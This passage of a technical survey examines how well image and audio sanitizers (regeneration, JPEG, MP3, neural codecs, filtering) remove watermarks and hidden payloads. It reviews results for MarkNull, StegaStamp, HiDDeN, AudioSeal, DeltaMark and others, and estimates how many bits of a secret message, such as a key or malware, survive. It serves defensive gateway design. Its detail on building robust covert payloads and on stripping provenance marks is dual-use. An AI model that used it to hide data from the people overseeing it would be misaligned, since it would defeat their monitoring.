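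The researchers also tested 20 images marked with Google's SynthID, which adds a watermark to finished pictures. An autoencoder removed none of the marks, while MarkNull and all the other advanced methods removed all 20. Google has not published its detector, so the researchers used the verification feature in its Gemini assistant. With only 20 images, a perfect result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. Images processed with a milder version of MarkNull had a PSNR of 25.4 dB, a typical error of 14 levels per pixel value, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of no perceptible damage.

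In *Disentangle and Drop*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to split a picture into a grey structural image and a remainder that holds colour and faint patterns. The network then rebuilds the picture almost entirely from the structural image. Across six message-carrying watermarks, the mean bit error rate was 0.400 at a PSNR of 29.0 dB, and the Tree-Ring detector missed 47% of marked pictures. Stronger settings raised the bit error rate to 0.521 and the miss rate to 90%, but lowered the PSNR to 18 dB, which means the picture is obviously damaged.

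### Marks turned into their opposite

Some removal methods make a detector fail by reversing the mark. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) describe an attack that reduces the AUC of four starting-noise marks to below 0.1. The AUC is the probability that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.1, the detector ranks the two wrongly more than 90% of the time, so reversing its scores would raise its AUC above 0.9. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a two-sided detector, which accepts either the expected pattern or its opposite.

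In the MarkNull tests, the same attack left Gaussian Shading with a bit accuracy of 31.7%, so a receiver could get about 68% of the bits right by flipping them. Cao and colleagues make this point about video watermarks but don't account for it in their average for still images. MarkNull's average of 53.1% includes 41.6% for Gaussian Shading and 42.9% for another watermark, SleeperMark, which offset results above 50%. If the bits are flipped wherever accuracy is below 50%, MarkNull's average rises to 57.3% and that of next-frame prediction rises from 57.5% to 58.1%. The two methods are then practically equal on this measure, although MarkNull damages the picture far less.

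Some of the remaining accuracy may not come from the payload. For HiDDeN, a mark that a neural network adds to the finished picture, accuracy was between 58% and 64% after each of the nine advanced removal methods. Such different methods are unlikely to leave the same amount of payload, so it is more likely that the decoder produces a default output that happens to match about 60% of the test message.

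### Why the results conflict

Three of these studies tested Tree-Ring against similar processing and got very different results. The table gives the share of watermarked images that the detector still found.

| Processing | Cao and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 83% | 12 to 19% | 96 to 98% |
| Diffusion | 78% | 0% | 85 to 99% |
| Controlled regeneration | 31% | 0.1% | 78% |

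The detection threshold may explain Kong and colleagues' low detection rates. They found Tree-Ring in only 8% of pictures after ordinary JPEG compression, compared with 91% in the MarkNull tests. Yet they also report 94.5% accuracy for the same compressed pictures. Because Tree-Ring carries no message, this is presumably the share of marked and unmarked pictures that the detector sorts correctly at the best threshold. The 8% and 94.5% figures can both be right if the detection rate used a threshold that suited unprocessed pictures but not compressed ones.

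After MarkCleaner, the accuracy for Tree-Ring was still 79.5%. If this is the share of images correctly classified as marked or unmarked, the watermark had not disappeared. A majority vote over eleven images that are either all marked or all unmarked would be right about 99% of the time.

Results also depend on attack strength and image quality. Kong and colleagues recovered at least 99.8% of StegaStamp's bits after passing images through two published autoencoders, while Li and colleagues recovered only about 64% using what appear to be the same two. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues compressed the images more, since these autoencoders can compress lightly or heavily. Kong and colleagues matched the removal methods for image quality, which makes their comparison fairer but gives little evidence of what heavier processing would do.

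Cropping tests also differ between studies. Gaussian Shading dropped to 50.1% bit accuracy when Kong and colleagues cropped pictures and enlarged the rest to full size. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it kept 99.7% when half of each picture was removed and the gap filled with black. Enlarging moves the remaining content away from the positions the decoder reads, while black padding leaves it in place.

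Results also depend on the generator. *CLaW* (2026) reports that several marks resisted regeneration well in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but much less well in pictures from FLUX.1. MarkNull's theoretical guarantee assumes that the public model resembles the one that made the picture. In the tests on starting-noise marks, both models were versions of Stable Diffusion, so a less closely related generator could be harder to attack.

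A stricter false-positive limit can change the ranking of watermarks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average detection rate after ordinary edits was 97.9% for GaussMarker and 99.8% for SERUM. When Kociszewski and colleagues tightened the threshold until no clean test image was flagged as watermarked, GaussMarker's rate fell to 23.6% and SERUM's to 96.3%.

Shared benchmarks reduce these differences by running every mark through the same tests. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes two, WAVES and W-Bench. WAVES covers ordinary distortions, diffusion regeneration and adversarial attacks, and W-Bench tests eleven marks against regeneration, editing and image-to-video generation. The paper's own watermark test covers only routine processing, and according to the paper, surviving this does not mean a mark is secure against a determined opponent.

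A watermark can also have a good average survival rate across attacks and still fail every time against one of them. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a single code and decoder to work against every attack in a given family, with a limit on how much each regeneration may alter the picture.

### Finding a mark and reading a message

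A detector can use the evidence from the whole image to decide only whether a watermark is present, while a decoder has to divide that evidence among all the bits of a message.

Suppose that after cleaning, the receiver estimates the sign of each of the 16,384 noise values and gets 52% of them right. If the whole picture carries one known pattern, about 328 more signs match it than expected by chance. The standard deviation of the number of chance matches is 64, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would find the mark in 99.7% of pictures.

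If the picture carries a 64-bit message instead, each bit is spread over 256 values. The surplus is about 5 matching values per bit, with a random variation of 8, and the decoder gets 74% of the bits right. It would recover the complete message from about one picture in 250 million. With 1,024 bits, accuracy falls to 56%, and even the best error-correcting code could deliver only about 19 bits in total.

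WaveMark shows the same gap with measured error rates. Cao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MarkNull, hide 64 bits in the starting noise, with 31 copies of each bit. They count the mark as present if at least 46 bits match, which would happen by chance in about one unmarked picture in 3,200. The first column of figures in the table gives their measured accuracy, and the other columns are estimates from it that assume errors are independent.

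| Processing | Bits correct | Mark found | All 64 bits correct | Capacity with ideal coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MarkNull | 88.7% | over 99.9% | 1 in 2,200 | 31 bits |
| Controlled regeneration | 79.5% | 95% | 1 in 2.4 million | 17 bits |
| Next-frame prediction | 54.2% | 0.3% | practically never | 0.3 bits |

The mark is easy to find after MarkNull because the detector checks for one known message. If it had to compare the picture with a million registered messages, an unmarked picture would match about 300 of them by chance. To identify the right user, the provider would have to raise the threshold, which would make it miss more marks. A receiver who knows nothing about a 64-bit message has to pick it out from 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

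### Which findings apply to secret messages

Watermarks in an image's starting noise can survive regeneration, so regeneration may not destroy secret payloads hidden there either. A sender who controls the generator and can choose the starting noise can hide a message in it, and a sanitizer that preserves the image's layout may preserve some of the message too. Someone who hides data in an existing photograph can't choose the noise, nor can an AI agent that only sends prompts to an image service.

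SERUM's gains from training are another reason to retrain the decoder when testing a sanitizer, but each of its detectors recognises only one fixed pattern. Zhu and colleagues point out that fixed patterns give information to outsiders, who can, for example, average many marked pictures. A sender who wants secrecy would therefore have to change the pattern often, and would need either a decoder that estimates the noise or a new detector for each pattern, which takes 9.5 hours to train in SERUM's case.

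Small displacements may destroy less of the payload than MarkCleaner's detection rates suggest. They move the payload but don't necessarily erase it, and a receiver can search for the right alignment. Trying 1,000 alignments makes chance matches more likely, so a detector for a 64-bit mark would have to require 50 matching bits instead of 42 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%. A payload that mostly survives the displacement can easily meet that requirement.

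High detection rates do not show that a large message would survive. SERUM's 99.6% detection rate after controlled regeneration is for a single known pattern, and even its version for 9,045 users carries only 13 bits per picture. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would need 20 pictures, and a 50-kilobyte piece of malware would need more than 30,000.

A sanitizer that removes watermarks also won't necessarily stop a secret message. At the mean error rate of 0.400 that Li and colleagues measured, a 64-bit watermark retains less than two bits of information. If a sanitizer caused the same error rate in the 8,192-byte payload from the Pulsar tests, about 1,900 bits could still get through, enough for seven 256-bit encryption keys.

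## Payloads built to survive printing and camera capture

A sender who starts from an existing photograph has no starting noise to choose, but can train a neural network to hide data so that it survives a particular kind of processing. Researchers have taken this furthest for pictures that someone prints or shows on a screen and then photographs, because a watermark that survives the camera can help trace a leak or link a poster to a web page. Their results indicate how much damage a well-prepared payload can withstand.

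### What a camera does to a picture

A camera rarely faces a picture squarely, so the rectangle becomes an irregular quadrilateral. For a flat picture and an ideal lens, a point (x, y) moves to

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1), y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1).

The four corners give eight equations for the eight unknowns, so a receiver who can find the corners can straighten the picture. But the photograph's pixels don't line up with the original's, so the receiver's program has to interpolate, which blurs fine detail.

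Small errors in locating the corners also affect decoding. If a payload pattern repeats every P pixels, a shift of s pixels multiplies the receiver's reading by cos(2πs/P). A two-pixel shift gives −1 when P = 4, which inverts every bit, but leaves 95% of the signal when P = 40. A payload that has to survive a camera therefore needs coarse patterns.

Printers and screens cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera adjusts exposure and white balance. Brightening a picture by a tenth of the full range lowers its PSNR to 20 dB. Movement and poor focus blur the picture, the sensor adds noise, and the camera usually saves the result as a JPEG. Photographs of screens also show moiré, light and dark bands caused by interference between the screen's pixel grid and the camera's sensor grid. If 100 rows of screen pixels fall on 99 rows of sensor pixels, the two grids go out of alignment and back once,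 which produces one broad band.

An organisation could clean pictures this way, but few would accept the shifted colours, lost detail and bands in everyday files.

### Training with simulated distortions

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, introduced the training method that most later schemes use. An encoder network hides the message, a noise layer distorts the picture, and a decoder network reads the message from the distorted version. A third network learns to distinguish loaded pictures from clean ones. Training the encoder and decoder minimises

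loss = message error + λ₁ · change to the picture + λ₂ · detectability,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two count. If a distortion wipes out a pattern, the message error rises. Training then shifts the message into patterns that survive, and the decoder learns to read them.

The training program has to calculate how a small change in the encoder's output affects the final error. JPEG's rounding usually cancels a tiny change in a coefficient, so the calculation gives zero and the encoder learns nothing. Zhu and colleagues replaced the rounding with a step that deletes mainly the finer wave patterns. They used this substitute only in training and tested the networks on real JPEG files.

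HiDDeN hid 30 bits in 128 by 128 pixel colour images. A version trained without distortions got 50% of the bits right after JPEG compression, which is no better than guessing. Training with simulated JPEG compression raised this to 85%. Without error correction, that is still too low, because fewer than 1% of 30-bit messages would arrive intact if errors were independent.

Training on distortions also made the payload more visible. In the brightness channel, the PSNR fell from 44.6 dB for the version trained without distortions to 30.1 dB for the one trained on simulated JPEG, and the typical change to a brightness value rose from 1.5 levels to 8. A single version trained on all the distortions reached 33.6 dB and was nearly as robust as the specialised versions in most cases.

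### StegaStamp and PIMoG

HiDDeN's designers tested it only on digital processing. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, added a simulation of the whole path from printer or screen to camera. During training, they moved the picture's corners by up to 10% of its width, blurred it, shifted its colours, added noise and compressed it. At its strongest, the noise alone had a standard deviation of 51 levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of 14 dB. For JPEG, they replaced the rounding of a coefficient x with

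q(x) = x³ if |x| < 0.5, and q(x) = x otherwise.

This pushes small coefficients towards zero, much as rounding does, but still lets the program calculate the effect of a small change.

StegaStamp hides 100 bits in a 400 by 400 pixel picture. The encoder first turns the message into a 50 by 50 grid and enlarges it eight times in each direction, so the payload starts out as a coarse pattern. During decoding, a detection network searches the photograph for pictures that carry a payload. The program fits a quadrilateral to each picture and warps the picture back into a square. The decoder's first layers then estimate and correct any remaining misalignment before the later layers read the bits.

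The researchers tested 105 pictures on three printers and three screens, with three cameras, for a total of 1,890 photographs. On average, the decoder got 98.7% of the bits right, but some combinations did worse. When a webcam photographed prints from an office laser printer, at least a quarter of the photographs had six or more wrong bits. The error-correcting code used in a separate demonstration, with 56 message bits and 40 check bits, works only when there are fewer than five errors, so it would probably have failed on those photographs. However, the receiver can take more photographs and needs only one that decodes correctly.

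Longer messages required larger changes to the picture. The researchers trained four versions and adjusted each until it recovered at least 95% of its bits.

| Message length | PSNR | Typical change (levels) | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 bits | 29.9 dB | 8 | 0.100 |
| 100 bits | 28.5 dB | 10 | 0.101 |
| 150 bits | 26.5 dB | 12 | 0.128 |
| 200 bits | 21.8 dB | 21 | 0.184 |

Even at 100 bits, the pattern is sometimes visible in large smooth areas.

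PIMoG (Fang and colleagues, 2022) focuses on photographs of screens. According to *Sim-to-Real* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), it approximates the complicated noise in these photographs as a combination of lighting changes, moiré and Gaussian noise. It also simulates perspective. The default version in a software library documented in ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.pimog.wrapper* hides 30 bits in 128 by 128 pixels, as HiDDeN does.

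### A comparison from 2026

In *TIACam*, Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong (2026) compared all three schemes on more than 300 photographs of screens, more than 200 of prints, and a set of screenshots with varied backgrounds. The table gives the share of bits each decoder got right. The last column gives the number of message bits that could get through a screen photograph with ideal coding, estimated from the capacity formula.

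| Scheme and message | Screen photo | Print photo | Screenshot | Reliable bits (screen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiDDeN, 30 bits | 70.6% | 67.1% | 74.5% | 4 |
| HiDDeN, 100 bits | 68.8% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 10 |
| PIMoG, 30 bits | 82.3% | 75.7% | 79.7% | 10 |
| PIMoG, 100 bits | 80.1% | 72.3% | 78.6% | 28 |
| StegaStamp, 30 bits | 93.8% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 20 |
| StegaStamp, 100 bits | 91.2% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 57 |

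HiDDeN's bit accuracy of 68.8%, for example, is an error rate of 0.312. Each embedded bit then has a capacity of about 0.10, so the 100 bits can reliably carry about 10 bits of information. This estimate may be too high if the decoder's default output happens to resemble the test messages, as HiDDeN's seemed to in the MarkNull tests.

Accuracy barely fell when the message grew from 30 to 100 bits, so the longer messages delivered nearly three times as much information. In StegaStamp's own tests, the changes to the image were more visible when the message was longer. The same may be true in Tanvir and colleagues' tests, but they do not report how much each scheme altered the pictures.

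The original HiDDeN paper included no camera tests, so the method's low scores don't contradict it. When Tancik and colleagues printed and photographed images encoded with HiDDeN, the decoder got 65% of the bits right, close to the result in the new comparison.

The results for StegaStamp and PIMoG are harder to reconcile with other tests. *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) and *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also tested both schemes by photographing screens, and reported far fewer errors.

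| Test | Message and picture size | StegaStamp | PIMoG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tancik and colleagues | 100 bits, 400 × 400 | 97.7 to 99.8% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 bits, 400 × 400 | 99.7 to 99.9% | 98.4 to 100% |
| NiMark | 30 bits, 128 × 128 | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| TIACam | 30 bits, 128 × 128 | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| TIACam | 100 bits, 128 × 128 | 91.2% | 80.1% |

Picture size explains part of the difference. Storing 100 bits in 400 by 400 pixels leaves 1,600 pixels per bit, compared with 164 in the smaller picture, so the decoder can average out much more noise.

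But the NiMark and TIACam tests gave different results even though both used the same picture size for their 30-bit messages, so the test conditions must matter too. Tancik and colleagues worked in a darkroom, fixed the prints in a rig, mounted the cameras on a tripod and cropped the photographs by hand. Chen and colleagues also used a tripod and triggered the phone remotely. The NiMark figures are for one phone held 30 cm directly in front of one laptop screen. Tanvir and colleagues used various monitors and phones, and photographed the prints under different lighting and from different angles.

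Tanvir and colleagues don't explain how they trained the older schemes or aligned their photographs. They probably did some cropping before decoding, judging by their results for MuST, another watermark. Its decoder did no better than chance when they shifted a picture by 10%, yet it got 81.8% of the bits right after a screen photograph. A photograph with background around the picture would normally shift it by more than 10%. Poor alignment could still account for some of the errors.

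When judging a sanitizer, it is safer to assume that a sender can achieve the higher figures, because the sender can choose a large picture and the receiver can use a tripod and crop by hand.

### Watermarks stored outside the picture

TIACam itself recovered 95% to 99% of the bits in the same tests, but it is a zero-watermark, which leaves the picture unaltered and links it to a message through a separately stored record. A network computes a list of features, F, that describe the picture's content. The owner chooses a message and fits one row of numbers, Cᵢ, for each bit, so that F · Cᵢ is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. To check a photograph later, the owner computes its features and multiplies them by the stored rows.

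The owner can fit such a record to almost any picture and message, so no one can tell from the picture alone which message the owner chose. A secret sender would have to send the receiver the record by another route.

NiMark derives 1,024 bits from the picture and compares them, position by position, with the 1,024 bits of the message. It stores a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ. The resulting record is as long as the message, so sending it would be no easier than sending the message. The picture serves as a key for decoding the record and does not carry the message.

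In the screen test, NiMark got only 0.46% of the bits wrong. Such a low error rate means little unless decoding requires the picture. When Wu and colleagues removed the position-by-position comparison from NiMark, the error rate dropped to zero even with the wrong picture, because the network had copied the message into the record. RHFM, one of the nine older zero-watermarks they tested, had an error rate of 21% with the right picture and 24% with a wrong one, so its record also contained most of the message. With the complete NiMark system, wrong pictures gave error rates of 40% to 54%, close to guessing.

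TIACam falls in between. When Tanvir and colleagues generated a second picture from the same caption and paired it with the first picture's record, they still recovered 84% of the bits on average. Operators should leave zero-watermarks out of estimates of how much hidden data survives in a file.

### Robust to one distortion, weak against another

Tancik and colleagues trained StegaStamp with different sets of distortions, then printed the pictures on a consumer printer and photographed them with a phone to measure how much each kind of training contributed.

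| Distortions in training | Bits correct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Noise, colour shifts and JPEG | 51% |
| Perspective and blur | 89% |
| All of these | 99% |

A network trained to survive noise, colour shifts and JPEG compression was thus useless once the camera also moved and resampled the pixels.

Real photographs are not necessarily better training material than simulations. Light Field Messaging, an earlier scheme, used a network trained to simulate capture from over a million photographs of screens, taken with 25 combinations of display and camera. Its decoder got 93% of the bits right on photographs of screens, but only 61% on photographs of prints. Wu and colleagues note that such learned simulations often do worse on devices missing from their training data.

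Hand-written simulations are also incomplete. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) criticises StegaStamp for reducing the camera to simple image operations, which may not represent varied lighting and shadows. The paper reports better results in many physical scenes after training with 3D rendering. When Tanvir and colleagues trained their zero-watermark with a fixed set of distortions instead of ones that adapted during training, accuracy on photographs of prints fell from 95.3% to 87.4% for 100-bit messages.

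Training against one kind of distortion sometimes protects against others. The StegaStamp version trained only on perspective and blur also became more resistant to JPEG compression, perhaps because blur and compression both remove fine detail. The full version could decode images partly covered by other objects, although its training had included no such images.

A sanitizer can therefore gain a lot from a distortion that the sender did not expect, such as a warp that hardly changes how the picture looks. The advantage may not last against an adaptive sender, who can train with the same warp. Gateway processing is also easier to simulate than a camera, because it is software with no lens, lighting or paper to model. A designer who tests a sanitizer against adaptive senders should retrain the encoder as well as the decoder.

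These schemes are limited mainly by how little data they can carry. At 56 message bits per picture, a StegaStamp sender would need five pictures for a 256-bit encryption key and more than 7,000 for a 50-kilobyte piece of malware. The changes to the picture are a weaker constraint, because better simulations can make them smaller. S2R, introduced in Wu and colleagues' *Sim-to-Real*, starts with a hand-written simulation and trains a second network to make its output resemble real photographs of screens. In the same team's NiMark tests, S2R hid 64 bits in 128 by 128 pixels at a PSNR of 42.3 dB, a typical change of only two levels. After a screen photograph, 3.5% of the bits were wrong, which leaves a capacity of about 50 message bits. StegaStamp had fewer errors in that test, but it carried only 30 bits and changed the pictures almost three times as much.

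## Cleaning audio by filtering, lossy codecs and neural resynthesis

Rounding, compression and regeneration work on audio as well as on images, but a sender can hide data in different places in audio. People cannot hear very high frequencies, or very faint sounds next to loud ones, so data can be hidden in both. Recordings are also long, so even five bits per second adds up to more than two kilobytes in an hour.

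### Where audio payloads sit

A digital recording is a list of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave taken many thousands of times a second. The simplest payloads sit in the samples' lowest bits.

A sender can also add tones that are too high or too faint to hear, using one pitch for a 0 and another for a 1. The ultrasonic payload Metere tested switched between 21.5 and 22.5 kHz at 50 symbols a second, fast enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about five seconds.

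Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2019), in *Hide and Speak*, mention two older methods, which use echoes and phase. In echo hiding, the sender adds a faint, slightly delayed copy of the sound:

y(t) = x(t) + a · x(t − d).

An echo delayed by 1 millisecond might stand for 0, and one delayed by 1.5 milliseconds for 1. The echo follows the original so closely that listeners don't hear it as a separate sound, but the receiver can find the delay by comparing the recording with shifted copies of itself. Phase coding treats the sound as a sum of waves and shifts some of them within their cycles. This alters the waveform, often with little audible effect.

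Neural networks instead learn patterns that spread over time and frequency. Kreuk and colleagues trained a network to hide one spoken sentence inside another. When they asked listeners to tell the recordings with hidden speech from the originals, 51.2% of the answers were right, about what guessing would give.

### Removing ultrasound

A recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate, because each cycle of a wave needs more than two samples. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second therefore contains nothing above 8 kHz, so converting a file to that rate removes an ultrasonic payload.

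The converter has to filter out the high frequencies before it drops any samples. Suppose it simply keeps every third sample of a 48 kHz file. For every whole number n,

cos(2π · 21,500 · n / 16,000) = cos(2π · 5,500 · n / 16,000),

because the two angles differ by exactly n full turns. The 21.5 kHz tone becomes a tone at 5.5 kHz, and the one at 22.5 kHz moves to 6.5 kHz. The receiver can still read the payload, and listeners may now hear it too.

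Metere's filter keeps the sampling rate. It calculates the strength of every frequency in the clip, sets everything below 20 Hz or above 20 kHz to zero, and converts the result back to samples. The receiver's accuracy fell from 100% to 52.7%. The filter deletes the whole band that held the payload, so the 2.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing are probably due to chance.

Limiting the bandwidth does much less damage to payloads in the frequencies that remain. When Kreuk and colleagues downsampled their carriers from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second, the signal-to-noise ratio of the recovered hidden speech dropped only from 8.8 to 7.7 dB.

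*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) tested three watermarks on 2,000 three-second clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Two of them, AudioSeal and WavMark, add a learned pattern to the finished waveform. The paper introduces the third, DeltaMark, which is designed to survive neural codecs. Each watermark carried 16 bits. The table gives the share of clips in which the detector found the mark, followed by the share in which it also read all 16 bits correctly.

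| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing above 750 Hz | 99.5%, 3.0% | 88.1%, 71.8% | 95.4%, 36.6% |
| Nothing below 1.5 kHz | 76.1%, 0.5% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 13.8% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 52.0%, 34.8% | 6.6%, 1.5% | 99.7%, 61.5% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100%, 100% | 96.7%, 86.9% | 100%, 96.5% |

A filter that removes frequencies above 750 Hz muffles speech and erases many consonants, so no gateway could use it routinely. Even after this filtering, the detectors found most of the marks. DeltaMark's 99.7% detection rate in white noise overstates its performance, because its detector also flagged 15.1% of unmarked clips under that noise.

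WavMark's result depends heavily on the test. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) could not detect its watermark at all after removing frequencies above 2 kHz, a milder cutoff than 750 Hz. Brulec and colleagues may have used a filter with a gentler slope, which would leave weakened high frequencies for the decoder to use.

### A floor for faint tones

Metere's filter removes faint tones inside the audible range by deleting every frequency much weaker than the loudest one. He tested it on a 5 kHz tone 60 dB below the loudest part of the sound, or a thousandth of its amplitude. The filter cut the receiver's accuracy from 99.4% to 51.1%.

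The carrier in Metere's published example was a 170-millisecond synthetic chord of three pure tones. The filter deleted about 85% of the frequency values in the audible band (5,792 values). The chord hardly changed because almost all of its energy was in a few of the remaining values. Speech and music have energy across nearly the whole band, including from breath, room echo and the hiss of an "s", and Metere reports no listening test on either.

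A floor of this kind is harsh on noise-like sounds. A steady note concentrates its energy in very few frequencies, whereas a hiss spreads its energy over all of them. If the filter analyses N samples at once, a hiss with the same total power as the note is weaker at each frequency by

10 log₁₀(N/2) decibels.

At 48,000 samples a second, this is 36 dB for a 170-millisecond clip and 54 dB for a ten-second recording. The floor has to be at −60 dB or higher to catch Metere's test tone, so in the ten-second recording it would start to remove parts of a hiss only 6 dB weaker than the note, such as applause over the last chord of a concert. The remaining fragments of hiss could sound like random faint whistles.

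Analysing the recording in short frames reduces this damage. But in a pause between words, the hidden tone may be the loudest sound in its frame, so a floor set relative to the loudest frequency would keep it. Adding an absolute limit could remove the tone but might also delete quiet speech. The sender can also raise the payload just above the floor and place it next to louder sounds that mask it. Neither of Metere's filters specifically targets data encoded as audible tones.

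### MP3 and other lossy codecs

A loud sound masks fainter ones close to it in pitch and time. MP3, AAC and Opus (a codec common in internet calls) use this to save space. The encoder cuts the sound into short frames and converts each one into frequency coefficients, much as JPEG does with blocks of pixels. It estimates how much error each frequency band can contain before listeners notice and rounds the coefficients accordingly, so a masked tone smaller than half a rounding step disappears.

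As with JPEG, payloads that change the audio more can survive. The table shows how well Kreuk and colleagues recovered the hidden speech after processing the carrier.

| Processing | Signal-to-noise ratio of hidden speech |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.8 dB |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 6.9 dB |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 5.3 dB |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 2.2 dB |
| Rounding samples from 16 to 8 bits | 0.3 dB |

At 0.3 dB, the errors are almost as strong as the hidden speech. Rounding to 8 bits did more damage than the lowest MP3 rate, probably because it adds noise to the quiet passages too. Listeners can hear that noise as hiss. The hidden sentence was also unusually fragile. When Chernin and Fetaya rounded speech to 8 bits, their detectors still found nearly all the marks of six watermarking schemes.

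They also compressed 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings to MP3 at progressively lower bitrates. They set each detector to flag 1% of clean recordings, which caps the F1 score at about 0.995. WavMark scored 0.962 at 24 kbps, 0.386 at 16 kbps and zero at 8 kbps. At 8 kbps, AudioSeal scored 0.858 and CRAW, their own mark, scored 0.994.

Generated audio can carry a payload through MP3 compression with very few errors. *PRoADS*, which hides the payload in the starting noise of an audio diffusion model, reports that 0.15% of the bits were wrong after MP3 compression at 64 kbps. If the errors are independent, more than 98% of the channel's capacity remains. These studies don't cover Opus, so an operator who plans to use it would need to test it separately.

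### Rebuilding sound from discrete codes

MP3 keeps a rounded version of the original sound, whereas a neural codec describes the sound with entries from a learned list, called a codebook, and synthesizes a new waveform from that description. EnCodec, the codec in most of the tests below, turns each second of sound into 75 frames of 128 numbers each. For each frame, it finds the closest of 1,024 entries in the first codebook, subtracts that entry, and describes the remainder with the next codebook. Choosing among 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so each codebook adds 750 bits per second. EnCodec uses four codebooks at 3 kbps and 32 at 24 kbps.

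As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The codec encodes 0.73 as 0.5 + 0.2 and outputs 0.70. If a payload changes 0.73 to 0.74, the codec picks the same entries and the change is lost. If the payload changes it to 0.80, the codec picks 1 and −0.2, which add up to 0.80, so the change survives.

The new waveform can differ greatly from the original even when the two sound alike. Brulec and colleagues passed speech through EnCodec's encoder and decoder without using the codebooks. The output scored 0.978 on STOI, an intelligibility measure with a maximum of 1, but the difference between the output and the original had about an eighth of the power of the speech. A payload in the lowest bits of the samples has practically no chance of surviving this.

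The output depends only on the codes, and a three-second clip at 3 kbps has 9,000 bits of codes, so at most 9,000 bits of any payload can get through. The practical limit is far lower because the codes also have to describe the speech.

Brulec and colleagues ran their clips through EnCodec at several rates and up to four times in a row. As before, the figures are the share of marks detected and the share of clips with a complete message.

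| EnCodec setting | AudioSeal | DeltaMark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 kbps, one pass | 100%, 65.0% | 99.9%, 84.0% |
| 24 kbps, four passes | 11.2%, 0.6% | 89.3%, 24.6% |
| 12 kbps, one pass | 97.9%, 19.8% | 99.4%, 75.8% |
| 6 kbps, one pass | 60.5%, 0.1% | 92.5%, 37.0% |
| 3 kbps, one pass | 41.5%, 0.0% | 54.6%, 4.1% |
| 1.5 kbps, one pass | 26.9%, 0.0% | 7.3%, 0.0% |

The detector never found WavMark, even after a single pass at 24 kbps. The detector requires an exact match of a 16-bit pattern, so it could have missed a mark that was only slightly damaged. But *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) counted individual bits and found that WavMark's decoder got 50% of them right after EnCodec at 12 kbps and below, which is no better than guessing.

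DeltaMark's payload survives better than its low share of complete messages suggests. If bit errors were independent, complete messages in 24.6% of clips would mean that about 92% of the bits were correct, leaving a capacity of roughly 9 of the 16 bits per clip. At 3 kbps, where only 4.1% of messages were complete, the same calculation gives about 5 bits per clip, so a sender with good error correction would need two and a half minutes of speech to send a 256-bit encryption key.

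The detection rate also depends on the detector. At 6 kbps, Brulec and colleagues found AudioSeal in 60.5% of clips, while Chernin and Fetaya's F1 score of 0.150 corresponds to only about 8%. Brulec and colleagues used AudioSeal's own detector, which checks for the mark directly and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unmarked clips at this setting. Chernin and Fetaya instead counted correct message bits. Wu and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of 61% at the same rate, and with that accuracy a rule requiring at least 13 of 16 correct bits would find the mark in about 8% of clips. The studies' results are therefore consistent on how much of the message survives, even though their detection rates differ.

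### Payloads built for neural codecs

DeltaMark adds the payload to the 128-number frames inside EnCodec, and the decoder then turns them into sound. A given message always produces the same change, whatever the recording. Brulec and colleagues trained one version without passing its output through a codec, and the detector still found the payload in 87.0% of clips after four codec passes at 24 kbps. Only 4.4% of messages were recovered in full, compared with 24.6% for the version trained with a codec.

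To find out why the mark survives, the researchers measured how much of a change to the frames was left after another pass through EnCodec. At 6 kbps, 37.5% of DeltaMark's change remained in its original direction, compared with 15.8% for a random change of the same size. Training had produced changes that the codec tends to reproduce as if they were part of the speech.

NeuMark spreads its 16 bits over all eight codebook layers of another codec, SpeechTokenizer. Wu and colleagues tested two versions on 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings. The more robust one had a bit accuracy of 92% after EnCodec at 3 kbps and almost 100% after two versions of DAC, a codec not used in its training.

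Some of their other results show that a message can survive even when detection fails. After the 24 kHz version of DAC, WavMark's detection score was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, but 91% of its message bits were correct. After the 16 kHz version, AudioSeal's bit accuracy was 31%. Unless that is a side effect of the decoder's default output, a receiver could flip every bit and get 69% of them right.

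CRAW changes the spectrogram, a record of how strong each frequency is over time, and keeps the original phases. It does not need a codec to produce its carrier. Chernin and Fetaya compared it with five older marks, and the table gives the F1 scores for CRAW and four of them. CRAW's training included a different neural codec but none of the five kinds of processing in the table.

| Processing | WavMark | AudioSeal | Timbre | AWARE | CRAW |
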